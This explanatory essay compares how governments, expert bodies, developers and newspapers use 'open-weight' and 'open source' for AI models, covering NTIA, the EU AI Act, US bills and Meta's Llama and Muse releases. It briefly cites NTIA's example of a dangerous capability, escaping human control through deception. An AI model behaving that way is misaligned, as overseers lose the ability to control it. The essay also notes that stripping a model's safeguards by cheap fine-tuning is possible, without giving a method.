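Suppose two companies release the same model. Company A publishes the weights and deployment code, and Company B publishes those plus the training data. Both say they filtered text about dangerous pathogens out of the training data, and that the model answered 90 of 100 questions correctly on a biology exam.

A misuser can do almost the same things with either release. Both let the misuser run the model in private, remove its safeguards and try to teach it about pathogens. Company B's data adds little, because the misuser already has the model trained on it and the filter has removed the most useful passages. If the filter missed something rare and dangerous, though, the misuser could find it in the data and might not even need the model.

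An auditor gains far more from the data. With Company A's release, the auditor can confirm the score of 90, try some new questions and measure how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the missing knowledge. With Company B's, the auditor can also search the training data for the exam questions. If 40 of them turn up there and the model answered all 40 correctly, it got 50 of the other 60 right, so 83% is a fairer estimate of its ability than 90%. The auditor can also look for documents that the filter missed, and may find the dangerous one before a misuser does, though by then anyone could have downloaded it.

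The auditor still has to trust that Company B published the real data, since the company could have removed the embarrassing parts. If Company B also released its training code and checkpoints, the auditor could repeat a short part of the training and check whether the result came close to the next checkpoint. Company A could offer some of the same assurance by letting an independent auditor search its data in private, but everyone else would have to trust the auditor's account of it.

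## Which terms governments and expert bodies use

Officials choose their terms partly according to what concerns them. American officials worried about security have mostly used terms about a model's weights, which a misuser would want, while the EU's legislators, who wanted to spare some developers paperwork, chose a term about the licence. Hardly any official text makes a rule depend on whether the developer has published the training data, which an auditor would want.

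### "Widely available" weights

President Biden signed *EO 14110*, an executive order on AI, in October 2023. Its section on downloadable models refers to "dual-use foundation models" whose weights are "widely available", and doesn't call them open. The only explanation of "widely available" is an example, weights that are "publicly posted on the internet". That wording would also cover leaked weights, since it doesn't specify who must post them.

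The phrase had little effect because this section of the order put no duties on developers who publish weights. It gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report on the risks and benefits of such models and possible ways to manage them.

The job of turning the phrase into a category fell to NTIA, which received 332 comments and published its report in July 2024. NTIA built the category in two steps. A dual-use foundation model is one that:

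- learned from broad data and is useful in many contexts
- has at least tens of billions of weights
- performs well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or would do so after easy modification

NTIA's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. A model belongs in the category even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses. The second step is the public release of the weights, by download or in some other way.

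Neither step covers the licence, the training code or the training data, so NTIA lists Meta alongside Ai2 and EleutherAI, which publish far more, as developers of models with widely available weights. This grouping is sensible for a report about misuse. The size requirement is harder to defend. NTIA gives models with fewer than 10 billion weights as an example of what the category excludes, and the protein models in the data-filtering experiments had at most three billion. Those protein models would also fail the "broad data" requirement, although specialised biological models are among those that worry biosecurity researchers.

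NTIA advised the government to monitor these models but not restrict them for now. It thought the evidence was not enough to determine whether restrictions were justified then or ever would be. It recommended that officials first collect evidence, for example by supporting research and encouraging audits, then evaluate it against agreed thresholds, and only then consider steps such as limiting access to a model's weights. It also recommended measuring how long abilities that first appear in closed models take to reach open ones.

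NTIA admits that under this plan, evidence of a danger might arrive only after a developer has released a model that poses it. By then nobody can recall the weights. Measuring the lag helps somewhat, because closed models show what open-weight ones will probably be able to do some months later. But a lag of three to seven months leaves a government little time to agree on a restriction and put it into force.

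Even NTIA used three terms. The report's title refers to "widely available model weights" and its text to "open foundation models". In a fact sheet issued the same day, NTIA (2024) calls them "open-weight" models. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. NTIA's definition never had legal force, but "open-weight" has since become common in Washington.

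### The EU's "free and open-source" exemption

The wording matters more in the EU. The AI Act, which became law in 2024, places duties on anyone who provides a general-purpose AI model there, but exempts providers of "free and open-source" models from some of them. The European Commission (2025) explained the exemption in guidelines published that July, shortly before the duties took effect.

| Duty | Does the exemption remove it? |
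|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation about training, testing and evaluation for the authorities | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build the model into their products | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, for developers based elsewhere | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | No |
| Publish a summary of the training content | No |

A developer must meet three conditions to qualify, as WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains.

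First, the licence must let people obtain, use, modify and pass on the model. If any of these rights is missing, the developer loses the exemption. The Commission gives examples of terms that disqualify a licence: a restriction to research or non-commercial use, a ban on redistribution, a requirement to get a separate licence for some commercial uses, and extra conditions for companies with more than a certain number of users. For security reasons, developers may check who is downloading a model, but not in a way that unfairly discriminates, for example by country of origin.

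The Commission isn't quite consistent about other restrictions. It first allows only two limits on use, requirements to credit the developer and to share the model on similar terms. It then lets developers forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the ban is proportionate and based on objective criteria. WilmerHale's summary omits this exception and describes the licence as allowing "unrestricted" use. The exception matters for models like BLOOM, whose licence forbids some uses. The Open Source Initiative rejects every such licence, but the Commission might accept one if the forbidden uses were dangerous enough. "Open source" is therefore somewhat broader in EU law than in the definition most programmers know.

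The second condition is that the developer doesn't charge for the model. A developer can't offer it free to academics and sell it to businesses, or make it available only on a website that carries paid advertising. Demanding personal data in exchange for access also counts as charging, unless the developer needs the data strictly for security. Developers can still sell optional services. DeepSeek could sell access to R1 through its API without losing the exemption because anyone could download the same model for free.

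The third condition is that the developer publishes the weights, information about the architecture and information about how to use the model. The usage information includes the model's abilities, its limits and the technical means of building it into a product. This condition does not require publishing the training code or training data.

A model can therefore qualify even if its training data is not published. A new model released on R1's terms, with an MIT licence and free weights, would meet the licence and payment conditions. It would also meet the third condition if its documentation was good enough. The Commission accepts that such a release may reveal little about the data or how the developer complied with copyright law. It gives this as its reason for keeping the last two duties in the table.

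The reasoning behind the rest of the exemption is less convincing. The Act's recitals (the introductory notes that explain its purpose) treat a model as highly transparent if its weights, architecture and instructions are public, and the Commission relies on this to justify dropping the documentation duties. But weights don't show how a developer trained or tested a model, which the documentation for the authorities would have covered. The exemption also treats Olmo and R1 alike, so Ai2 gets no extra relief for publishing its data and code. The exemption is also meant to encourage research and innovation, and people can build useful products on R1 without knowing what data it was trained on, but these are better reasons for a subsidy than for an exemption from transparency rules.

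### Models with systemic risk

The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones. The European Commission explains in its *General FAQ* that developers of these models, open source or not, must notify it and take steps to make the models safe and secure. This addresses much of the concern that developers could avoid the rules by releasing dangerous models under a permissive licence.

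How well it works depends on the threshold. The law presumes that a model belongs in the category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took a little over half of that. R1 uses about 37 billion of its weights for any one token, so the rule of thumb used earlier for Olmo gives roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations for its pretraining. Both estimates are below the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but only if someone notices the model and argues for designating it.

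The Commission also uses a threshold to decide when a person who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties, which is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Ai2's fine-tuning run on Olmo used about 1/1,200 of the computing power of the whole training, or 1/400 of the threshold. Someone could therefore remove a model's safeguards and publish the result without coming near the threshold. The Commission says that it cares about significant changes in a model's abilities or systemic risk, and calls the computing figure only "indicative". The figure is a poor indicator of whether safeguards have been removed, because removing them takes little computing power.

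### "Published" weights in US export rules

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, the first US rule to control the export of model weights specifically. It would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more calculations, but it excluded weights that had been "published".

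Here the term determined whether the restriction applied. A company that kept a very large model private would have needed permission to send its weights to many countries, but one that posted the same file on the internet would not. This exemption looks perverse as a way to prevent misuse, since posting the file gives it to everybody, but it makes more sense for enforcement, because officials can't stop foreigners from downloading a public file. US export law has also long excluded public information.

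Under that law, material counts as "published" when the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Meta lets people pass on Llama 4 but attaches conditions, so lawyers could have disagreed about whether a much larger model released on the same terms was published. The question never had to be settled, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

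### The AI Action Plan

The White House published the Trump administration's own policy, *America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025. The plan describes open-source and open-weight models in a single sentence, as models that developers make freely available "for anyone in the world to download and modify", although the heading above it, "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI", suggests that they are two kinds of model. Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models* reproduces the text with comments.

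The sentence is true of both open-weight and open-source models, because every open-source model also has downloadable weights. It would not work as a definition, because it leaves out the training code and data that distinguish the two. The White House also lists benefits that depend on different parts of a release. Startups can avoid depending on a closed provider if they have the weights and a suitable licence. The White House adds that academic researchers often rely on a model's training data as well as its weights. Most open-weight models don't come with that data.

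The vagueness does little harm for now, because the administration wants to encourage both kinds of model and no developer gains or loses by being in one group. But if an agency offered grants or computing time under this heading, it would have to decide whether a company that published only weights could apply. People who welcomed the plan were already using only half of the phrase. Daniel Castro, a technology policy analyst, told FedScoop that supporting "open-source AI" was a smart strategy, and the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* has only the older term in its title.

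### Corrections by expert bodies in 2026

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and other scientists, is more explicit, stating that most models called "open source" are "more accurately described as 'open-weight'". It cites the missing training code and data and, in Llama's case, also the restrictive licence.

The correction carries some weight because over 100 experts contributed to the report, with advice from a panel that included members nominated by the governments of China, India and the United Kingdom. But it doesn't represent those governments' policy, since the panel gave only technical feedback and the report makes no policy recommendations. The report does note disagreement over whether a special rule for open-weight models should require stricter testing before release or grant exemptions from reporting.

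They use "open-weight" slightly inconsistently. Their table of release options lists BLOOM and fully open models in separate rows from "open-weight", but their chapter "Open-weight models" covers all three. Outside that table, the term is best read in its wider sense.

In a November 2026 framework by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and the developer Z.ai, Tse and colleagues also prefer "open-weight", calling "open source" a colloquial name for most frontier releases. They limit the framework to models whose risky abilities approach or match the best available, so that it doesn't burden people who publish small, harmless models. This scope is close to NTIA's but depends on ability alone, with no minimum size.

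Z.ai does not fully follow its own advice. In the company description at the front of the document, it takes credit for China's first "open-source trillion-parameter model".

### "Open source" in Chinese policy

That may reflect ordinary Chinese usage, since Chinese authorities also seem to prefer "open source". Tse and colleagues report that TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, wants developers of "open-source" models to work with open-source communities on disclosing risks, defining prohibited uses and clarifying who is responsible for security. This is an English paraphrase, so the exact word may come partly from the translation. The content is better evidence of how TC260 uses the term, because a developer who put its prohibited uses into a licence would no longer have an open source model under the Open Source Initiative's definition.

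*Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a March 2026 paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes China as having gone "all in on an open-source approach to AI". It adds that most Chinese labs publish "source code and weights". If "source code" means training code, this is wrong about R1, the best known of these labs' models. If it means the short programs that run a model, the claim is roughly right but isn't much evidence of openness.

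By the summer of 2026, the two House committees investigating American companies' use of Chinese models, the Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, had settled on calling the models "open-weight". *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), a July statement from the House Committee on Homeland Security, uses the term, and the report that the committees' chairmen published on 20 November uses it throughout (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026). The committees use "open-source" mainly for other things, such as the Chinese State Council's plan for an "open-source AI ecosystem" and a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

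"Open-weight" suits the chairmen's argument, which is about copying and doesn't depend on the licence. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into a product whose buyers never learn where it came from. The chairmen also warn that someone could remove the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model for a few thousand dollars of computing, which is consistent with the cost of fine-tuning Olmo.

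Some Chinese developers' licences now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which the chairmen see as the start of an attempt to profit from companies that have come to depend on the models. A model licensed this way is still open-weight as the chairmen use the term. The G7 ministers would put it in their "weights available" category, and under the Commission's guidelines it would lose the EU exemption.

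Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Such a ban would need to specify which models count as Chinese, which is difficult when an American firm has fine-tuned and renamed one. It would hardly need a definition of "open-weight", since a closed Chinese model would raise most of the same concerns and would also send users' data to its developer.

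Existing export controls don't help much here. Z.ai, which the chairmen call by its older name, Zhipu, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The list names organisations, not types of model, and restricts what Americans may send them, so it doesn't stop an American company from downloading Z.ai's weights.

### The US review of frontier models

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that created a category of "covered frontier models" and a voluntary scheme for the government to examine them. The Congressional Research Service describes it as stopping short of formal licensing. In August, Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that open-weight models made by US companies were exempt and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

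If the report is right, the definition of "open weight" now determines which American developers the review covers, and that definition isn't public. Outsiders can't tell whether a licence like Meta's would qualify, or whether a company could avoid the review by promising to publish the weights later.

The exemption is also hard to justify because open-weight releases are permanent, so a review beforehand is the last chance to prevent misuse. In the administration's favour, American open-weight models are about six months behind the best closed ones, so the government will usually have examined something more capable already. A review that slowed only American developers would also make Chinese models more attractive. Both arguments would fail if an American company published the weights of a frontier model.

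### Bills before Congress

Members of Congress have used different terms within a single bill. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act passed a House subcommittee on 1 September 2026 (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). Its short title uses "open-source", but its official title refers to supporting "American open artificial intelligence models" (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10152*, 2026). The bill would require the Commerce Department to promote these models, so the meaning of "open" would matter to a company that publishes weights under a restrictive licence.

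By contrast, *The Great American AI Act*, a June 2026 discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, treats open source and model weights as separate subjects in its contents list. One section would help people who maintain important open-source software, and another calls for a report on "model weight, data center, and open source security". Securing weights here presumably means protecting private ones from theft, which is unrelated to open source.

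The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would exempt "fully open-source" models from disclosure rules, according to FedScoop. Much could depend on the word "fully". The bill would make developers summarise their sources of training data, among other things. The public would lose nothing if the bill exempted a developer like Ai2, which has published the data itself. But if the exemption also covered developers who publish only weights, they could avoid disclosing information about training data that their releases leave out. The EU avoided this by keeping the data summary compulsory for everyone.

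The most ambitious bills regulate models based on how advanced they are. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Bills like these would still cover a model whose weights are published, unless they made an exception for it.

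There is already debate about whether lawmakers should add an exception. In October the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposed a legal safe harbour for open weights, which it describes as weights that a developer has made public and users can customise. A safe harbour protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions, so its definition of open weights would matter far more than the one in the Action Plan. Llama 4 might fit this description because users can customise it, even though some are not allowed to.

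### Llama 4 under the US and EU definitions

Llama 4 shows how much the choice of term can matter. NTIA's definition depends on the model's weights and capabilities, not on Meta's licence. The public can get the weights, and both Llama 4 models are large enough, with more than 100 billion weights each. It is less clear whether they perform well at dangerous tasks, or would after easy modification, and only testing could settle that. If so, Llama 4 is a dual-use foundation model with widely available weights, and NTIA would have the government monitor it.

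The AI Act's test starts with the licence, and Llama 4's licence fails it. Meta's special rule for companies with very many users almost exactly matches one of the Commission's examples of a disqualifying term. The exclusion of companies and individuals in the EU also seems to conflict with the rule against discrimination by country. The requirement to display "Built with Llama" would probably be allowed as a form of credit, and the ban on operating critical infrastructure might be allowed as a safety measure, but a single disqualifying term is enough to fail the test. Meta would therefore have to produce the full documentation for a new release on these terms.

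Meta would probably still be responsible for Llama 4 in the EU, even though Europeans aren't allowed to build on the model. The Commission treats the original developer as responsible for a model inside a product sold in the EU, unless the developer has clearly excluded the model from the EU market, including as part of other companies' products. Meta hasn't done this, because it lets Europeans use products that others have built with Llama 4.

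The table shows what would happen if Meta changed one thing at a time. It assumes that Llama 4 is capable enough for NTIA's category and doesn't have systemic risk.

| Release | In NTIA's category? | Exempt under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 as Meta released it | Yes | No |
| The same weights under the MIT licence | Yes | Yes |
| Meta's licence, with all the training data and code published | Yes | No |
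| Access only through a paid service | No | No |

Changing a model's licence affects only how the EU classifies it, while withdrawing the weights affects only NTIA's classification. Publishing all the training data wouldn't change either classification, although it would help an auditor more than the other changes would.

The two definitions also serve opposite purposes. NTIA used its term to pick out models that deserve more attention, while the EU uses its term to grant relief, so a broad definition means more scrutiny under NTIA's approach and less under the EU's. A company therefore has a reason to call its model "open source" in the EU that it did not have in the US in 2024. Since the reported exemption of August 2026, it has had a reason to do so in the US too, because public weights, which NTIA treated as grounds for monitoring a model, may now excuse an American developer from review.

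## What developers call their own models

Meta has published model weights under several quite different licences since 2023, so its announcements are a good test of whether a developer's descriptions of its models match the terms on which it releases them.

### From LLaMA to Llama 2

On 24 February 2023, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the first LLaMA in a Facebook post. He described it as a model to help researchers, promised it to "the AI research community" and said Meta was "committed to this open model of research", using "model" to mean a way of working. He didn't call LLaMA open source. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and the licence ruled out commercial use, so his description was accurate until the weights leaked.

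Five months later Zuckerberg introduced Llama 2 as "the next generation of our open source large language model", which implied that the first Llama had been open source too. The public could now download the weights, and most companies could build products on them. But Meta set limits on very large companies and on harmful uses, and it later kept those limits for Llama 4. Meta also barred anyone from using Llama 2's outputs to improve a rival language model.

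Meta also disclosed less about Llama 2's training data. In its paper on the first LLaMA, it had named the datasets and given the share of each, but in the Llama 2 paper it mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. Llama 2 was therefore easier to get and use than LLaMA but harder to scrutinise, and Meta began calling its models open source at the same time as it stopped naming the data.

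The Open Source Initiative objected within days. Its executive director, Stefano Maffulli, welcomed the wider access but wrote that Llama 2's licence was not open source, because it treated some users differently and forbade some purposes. Both restrictions violate the organisation's 1998 definition of open-source software. Maffulli did not need to raise the training data, and the organisation would not publish its definition of open-source AI for another 15 months. The dispute was much simpler than the later one over whether weights count as source, because Llama 2's licence violates the 1998 definition even if they do.

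In the Facebook post introducing Llama 2, Zuckerberg also argued that open software is safer because more people can examine it. This argument applies much less to weights than to code.

Meta continued to call its models open source. In a July 2024 essay, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", Zuckerberg called Llama 3.1 405B "the first frontier-level open source AI model" and compared Llama with Linux, the free operating system. Outsiders can build on both, but a company of any size may use Linux without asking permission, which Llama's licence does not allow.

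### Muse Glimmer

By July 2025 Zuckerberg was more guarded, writing in a letter that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. Meta released its next model, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg promised the Muse family would also include "new open source models".

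The first of these was Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that can run on a laptop. Meta launched it on 10 August 2026 alongside Zuckerberg's 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. The essay argued that society should distribute advanced AI widely, and called the idea that safety requires "an extreme concentration of power" inherently problematic. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* quotes a passage saying that Meta remains "strongly supportive of open source, including open source AI models" and will "resume releasing some open source models soon". *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) counted at least 16 references to open source in the essay.

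On its developer site, Meta calls Glimmer "an open-weight model built for local agents", a different term from the one its chief executive used.

The site's description is more accurate. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), Glimmer has the Apache 2.0 licence, so people may use it for any purpose. That makes it open-weight even in the strict sense that requires a permissive licence. But Griffin and Wagner note that Meta didn't release everything used to make it, so it doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

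Zuckerberg's argument in the essay would be just as strong if he said "open-weight" throughout. He wants individuals to be able to direct powerful AI themselves, without going through a few institutions. To do that, people need the weights and permission to use them, but hardly anyone needs the training data.

### Muse Spark Open

Meta also promised to release the weights of a much larger model, a version of Muse Spark 1.2. On the day of the Glimmer launch, Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that this would happen "in coming weeks". On 2 September Meta released a better model, Muse Spark 1.3. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta still planned to publish the weights of 1.2 but hadn't decided about those of 1.3.

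Meta released the weights on 15 October, 66 days after the promise, under the name Muse Spark Open, and announced them in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The model has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta says two high-end Apple desktop computers can run it.

The open-weight version of Muse Spark 1.2 differs slightly from the model Meta had been selling. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by a team at Meta, explains that this version had extra safety training because people would run it without the safeguards of Meta's own service. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), Lambert, who helped to build Ai2's Olmo models, estimates that the extra training lowered the model's score on the Artificial Analysis index by about one point. Lambert thinks this explains the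 model's scores better than the theory that the safety training had broken a version of 1.3.

Meta released the weights under its own Muse Model License. The announcement mentions "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use the model for free, which leaves open who has to pay. Lambert lists the main conditions:

- Products that use the model must display "Built with Muse".
- A company that makes more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate licence to deploy the model.
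- Users must accept a policy on permitted uses.
- These conditions also apply to the model's outputs and to models derived from it.

Companies may still use Muse Spark Open for internal research and applications.

The revenue limit of $20 million a month, or $240 million a year, is far stricter than Llama's limit of 700 million monthly users. Only a handful of companies have that many users, but many supermarket chains have that much revenue. A chain that put Muse Spark Open into a shopping app would have to negotiate with Meta even if the app earned nothing.

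The condition on outputs is also in tension with Zuckerberg's essay, in which he defended distillation. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) quotes him as wanting to protect "the principle that you can learn from anything you can observe". Meta's licence doesn't forbid people to learn from Muse Spark Open's answers, but Lambert finds it legally unclear whether they can safely train models on those answers. He thinks many users will probably ignore the terms and Meta will pursue only the worst violations. A cautious company's lawyers may not want to rely on Meta's restraint.

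Lambert says the policy on permitted uses alone makes the model "extremely not open-source" in the programmers' sense. Meta's headline does not use the term "open source", but the PyTorch post published the same day calls the model both "open-weight" and "a top open source choice for safety".

Meta has therefore used both terms for both models. Under the G7 categories, Glimmer is Open Weights AI and Muse Spark Open is Weights Available AI, but readers can't tell the difference from Meta's terms. Replacing "open source" with "open-weight" in the headline corrected the impression that Meta had published everything, but companies still couldn't tell from the new wording whether they were allowed to use the model.

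### Other developers' terms

Google was more careful from the start. When it released the first Gemma models in February 2024, it called them "open models" and explained in a post for developers that this meant free access to the weights under terms that might not be an open source licence. Gemma's terms forbade some uses. The phrase is accurate with that explanation, but on its own it could describe anything from Gemma to Olmo.

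OpenAI's August 2025 announcement accurately describes gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b as "open-weight" models, since they were released under Apache 2.0 without training data or pretraining code. But their names contradict that description, because "OSS" is the standard abbreviation of "open source software" among programmers. The names probably matter more, since many people will see them in a list of models and never read the announcement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already used both terms that year. In January he said the company needed a different "open source strategy", and by the end of March he was promising an "open-weight" model.

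In December 2023, Mistral described Mixtral 8x7B, which it released under the Apache 2.0 licence, as having "open weights". In May 2024 it called Codestral, a model for writing code, "open-weight", though Codestral's licence didn't allow commercial use. Mistral consistently used the term for any model people could download.

Chinese developers use "open source" more freely. DeepSeek called its V3 model "fully open-source" in December 2024, when the licence for the weights still prohibited some uses. A month later it used the same words for R1, although R1's MIT licence was much more permissive. Alibaba used both terms in its April 2025 post on Qwen3, writing of "open-weighting" the models near the start of the post and "open-sourcing" them near the end. Z.ai also used both terms for GLM-4.5 that July, offering "open-weights" for download on its website and calling the model "open-source"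 in the technical report.

Developers who publish their training data need a way to distinguish their models, because others already call theirs "open". Ai2 now calls Olmo "fully open". Nvidia describes its Nemotron family as open models with "open weights, training data, and recipes", where a recipe is the code and settings for each stage of training. This is clearer than any single label because it names the parts. In its technical writing, however, Nvidia promises only the data it has the right to redistribute. The licence it used for Nemotron 3 in December 2025 also ended the rights of anyone who disabled the model's safeguards without adding similar ones. Like BLOOM, Nemotron 3 came with a lot of training data but had a licence that the Open Source Initiative's definition would exclude.

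| Model | Developer's words | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (February 2023) | Open research | Non-commercial, approved researchers only |
| Llama 2 (July 2023) | Open source | Meta's own, with restrictions |
| Mixtral 8x7B (December 2023) | Open weights | Apache 2.0 |
| Gemma (February 2024) | Open models | Google's own, with restrictions |
| Codestral (May 2024) | Open-weight | Mistral's own, non-commercial |
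| DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | Open source | DeepSeek's own, with restrictions |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | Open source | MIT |
| Qwen3 (April 2025) | Both terms | Apache 2.0 |
| gpt-oss (August 2025) | Open-weight, with "oss" in the name | Apache 2.0 |
| Nemotron 3 (December 2025) | Open weights, data and recipes | Nvidia's own, with restrictions |
| Muse Glimmer (August 2026) | Both terms | Apache 2.0 |
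| Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Both terms | Meta's own, with restrictions |

Developers use both "open source" and "open-weight" for models with permissive licences and for models with restrictive ones, so neither term is a reliable guide to what a user may do. "Open-weight" describes the contents of a release better, because it doesn't suggest that the training data is included. Of the developers in the table, only Nvidia advertised a release of the training data.

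### Toscano's study of models labelled "open"

Most models come from individuals and small groups, whose habits could differ from those of large companies. In *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, Toscano described a study of how these developers use the word "open". Toscano, a public policy student at Duke University, did the research with mentoring from the Open Source Initiative and presented it at a conference in October 2025. The study did not aim to judge which models deserve the term.

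Toscano searched Hugging Face for models tagged "open" or "open source" and collected details of about 20,000, including the author, date, licence and description. The talk describes these as roughly 10% of all models on the site. That must be too high, because Hugging Face already hosted over a million models in 2024, and 20,000 would be at most 2% of them.

Nearly 60% of the models labelled "open" had no licence at all, though elsewhere in the talk Toscano says about half. Around 23% used Apache 2.0, the most common licence, and MIT came next. A small but growing share had custom licences, which often grant the freedom to use, study, modify and share a model but then limit it. One of Alibaba's licences for Qwen, for example, restricts products with more than 100 million active users. Others refer to a policy on another web page, which the developer can change.

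The missing licences are the most striking result. White and colleagues cited a count in which nearly 65% of all models on Hugging Face had no licence. The two counts used different samples, so the gap of about five points between them means little. Together, they suggest that developers who label a model "open" are hardly more likely than others to give people permission to use it.

Toscano also found many models under Creative Commons licences and calls this a mistake, since those licences aren't meant for software. It is a mistake for a model's code, but that is more debatable for the weights, because White and colleagues advise using a data licence for them.

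The search was crude. Toscano acknowledges that it returned models that didn't belong, and a search for "open" could easily pick up a model with "OpenAI" in its tags. The figures also count a hobbyist's experiment and a model with millions of users equally. Most of the models build on someone else's, so some licences may be missing because developers never thought about the question and didn't copy the original terms across. The results cover only licences, so they don't show how many of the 20,000 models came with training data or code.

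### Why developers choose one term over another

Google's choice of term is the best documented, because the company said that an "open model" might not have an open source licence. Other developers have explained at length why they publish weights but have said little about why they use a particular term, so most accounts of why they chose their terms are inferences.

Critics usually suspect that companies want the good reputation of open source software without its obligations. Meta has benefited from that reputation. Time reported that its strategy with Llama had "won it many fans in the software world", and Fortune (2026) says that Meta first tried to set itself apart from rivals by embracing open source. Neither report shows that Meta chose the phrase "open source" for that reason, since publishing the weights under any name would have won it many of the same fans. But Meta kept calling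 Llama "open source" for years after Maffulli objected, so by then the label can't have been an oversight.

Legal exemptions are a weaker explanation for Meta's choice. It called Llama 2 "open source" a year before the EU's AI Act became law, and its licences would fail the Act's test whatever it called the models. The label may matter more for future laws. In the August essay, as quoted by Fortune, Zuckerberg asked Washington to remove "the hurdles that make it harder for American open source models to compete". If Congress did so without defining the term, Meta would gain from a loose reading. The idea that Meta chose its wording with this in mind is a guess, and so is any link between the shift to "open-weight" in October and the report two months earlier that the White House had exempted American open-weight models from its review.

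Fear of lawsuits explains why developers keep training data private better than it explains what they call their models. In July 2023 a group of authors sued Meta for copyright infringement. Their complaint drew on Meta's own list of LLaMA's training data, which included Books3, a collection of pirated books. Llama 2 came out eleven days later with no such list. The timing suggests legal caution, but Meta had probably finished most of the Llama 2 paper before the lawsuit, and it also had a competitive reason to keep its training data private. Nvidia's explicit promise to share only what it is allowed to share is firmer evidence that rights matter. A company that isn't allowed to share all its training data has good reason to call its model "open-weight" and none to call it "open source".

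Habit probably explains much of the mixing of terms within a single announcement. Programmers have long used "open-source" as a verb meaning "publish", and Meta had already released widely used software, including the PyTorch library, under real open source licences. Meta's engineers announced Muse Spark Open on the PyTorch website, using "open weights" in the post's title and "open source" in its text. They are unlikely to have put the accurate term in the title if they were trying to pass the model off as open source.

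## How newspapers describe these models

Programmers can look up a model's licence, but most other people learn about these models from the news. For years, reporters called almost all of them "open source". Some now also use "open-weight", often in the same article as "open source".

### A study of 223 articles

The most detailed evidence comes from a 2025 paper by Paris, Guo and Moon of McGill University in Montreal. *One of Silicon Valley’s Most Divisive Topics* examines how newspapers in the United States, France and China wrote about openness in AI.

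They chose those countries because companies there had released well-known open models. They picked Le Monde for France, China Daily for China and four American newspapers: USA Today, The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. The Chinese newspaper had to be in English because the researcher who analysed the articles worked only in English and French.

The researchers searched Google and the newspapers' own websites for articles from January 2020 to March 2025, using eleven phrases such as "open source AI", "open model" and "open weights". After removing duplicates, they had about 2,400 articles. They kept the 223 that had at least one sentence entirely about openness in AI. Paris then read these in full, recorded each article's main subject and how much of the article concerned openness, and sorted the relevant passages into themes.

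Of the 156 English-language articles, 146 used "open source" for an AI model or system, and only four used "open weight" or "open weights". (The totals for the five newspapers add up to 158, so this count seems to leave out two articles.) Le Monde used the English phrase "open source" in 63 of its 65 articles. Across all six newspapers, 17 articles called AI "open source software".

Most of this coverage was recent and concerned a few companies. Only 16 of the articles appeared before June 2023, while 79 appeared in the ten weeks after DeepSeek released R1. Seventy-seven articles cited Llama as an example of an open model, 64 cited DeepSeek's models and 37 cited Mistral's. All three developers disclose very little about their training data.

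### How the newspapers defined openness

Paris and colleagues found 92 passages that defined openness in AI and recorded which part of the system each described as open. Some passages mentioned more than one part, so the counts add up to more than 92.

| Part mentioned | Definitions |
|---|---|
| Source code | 35 |
| Weights | 6 |
| "Technology" | 5 |
| The model | 5 |
| Data | 4 |
| Something else | 5 |
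| No part specified | 40 |

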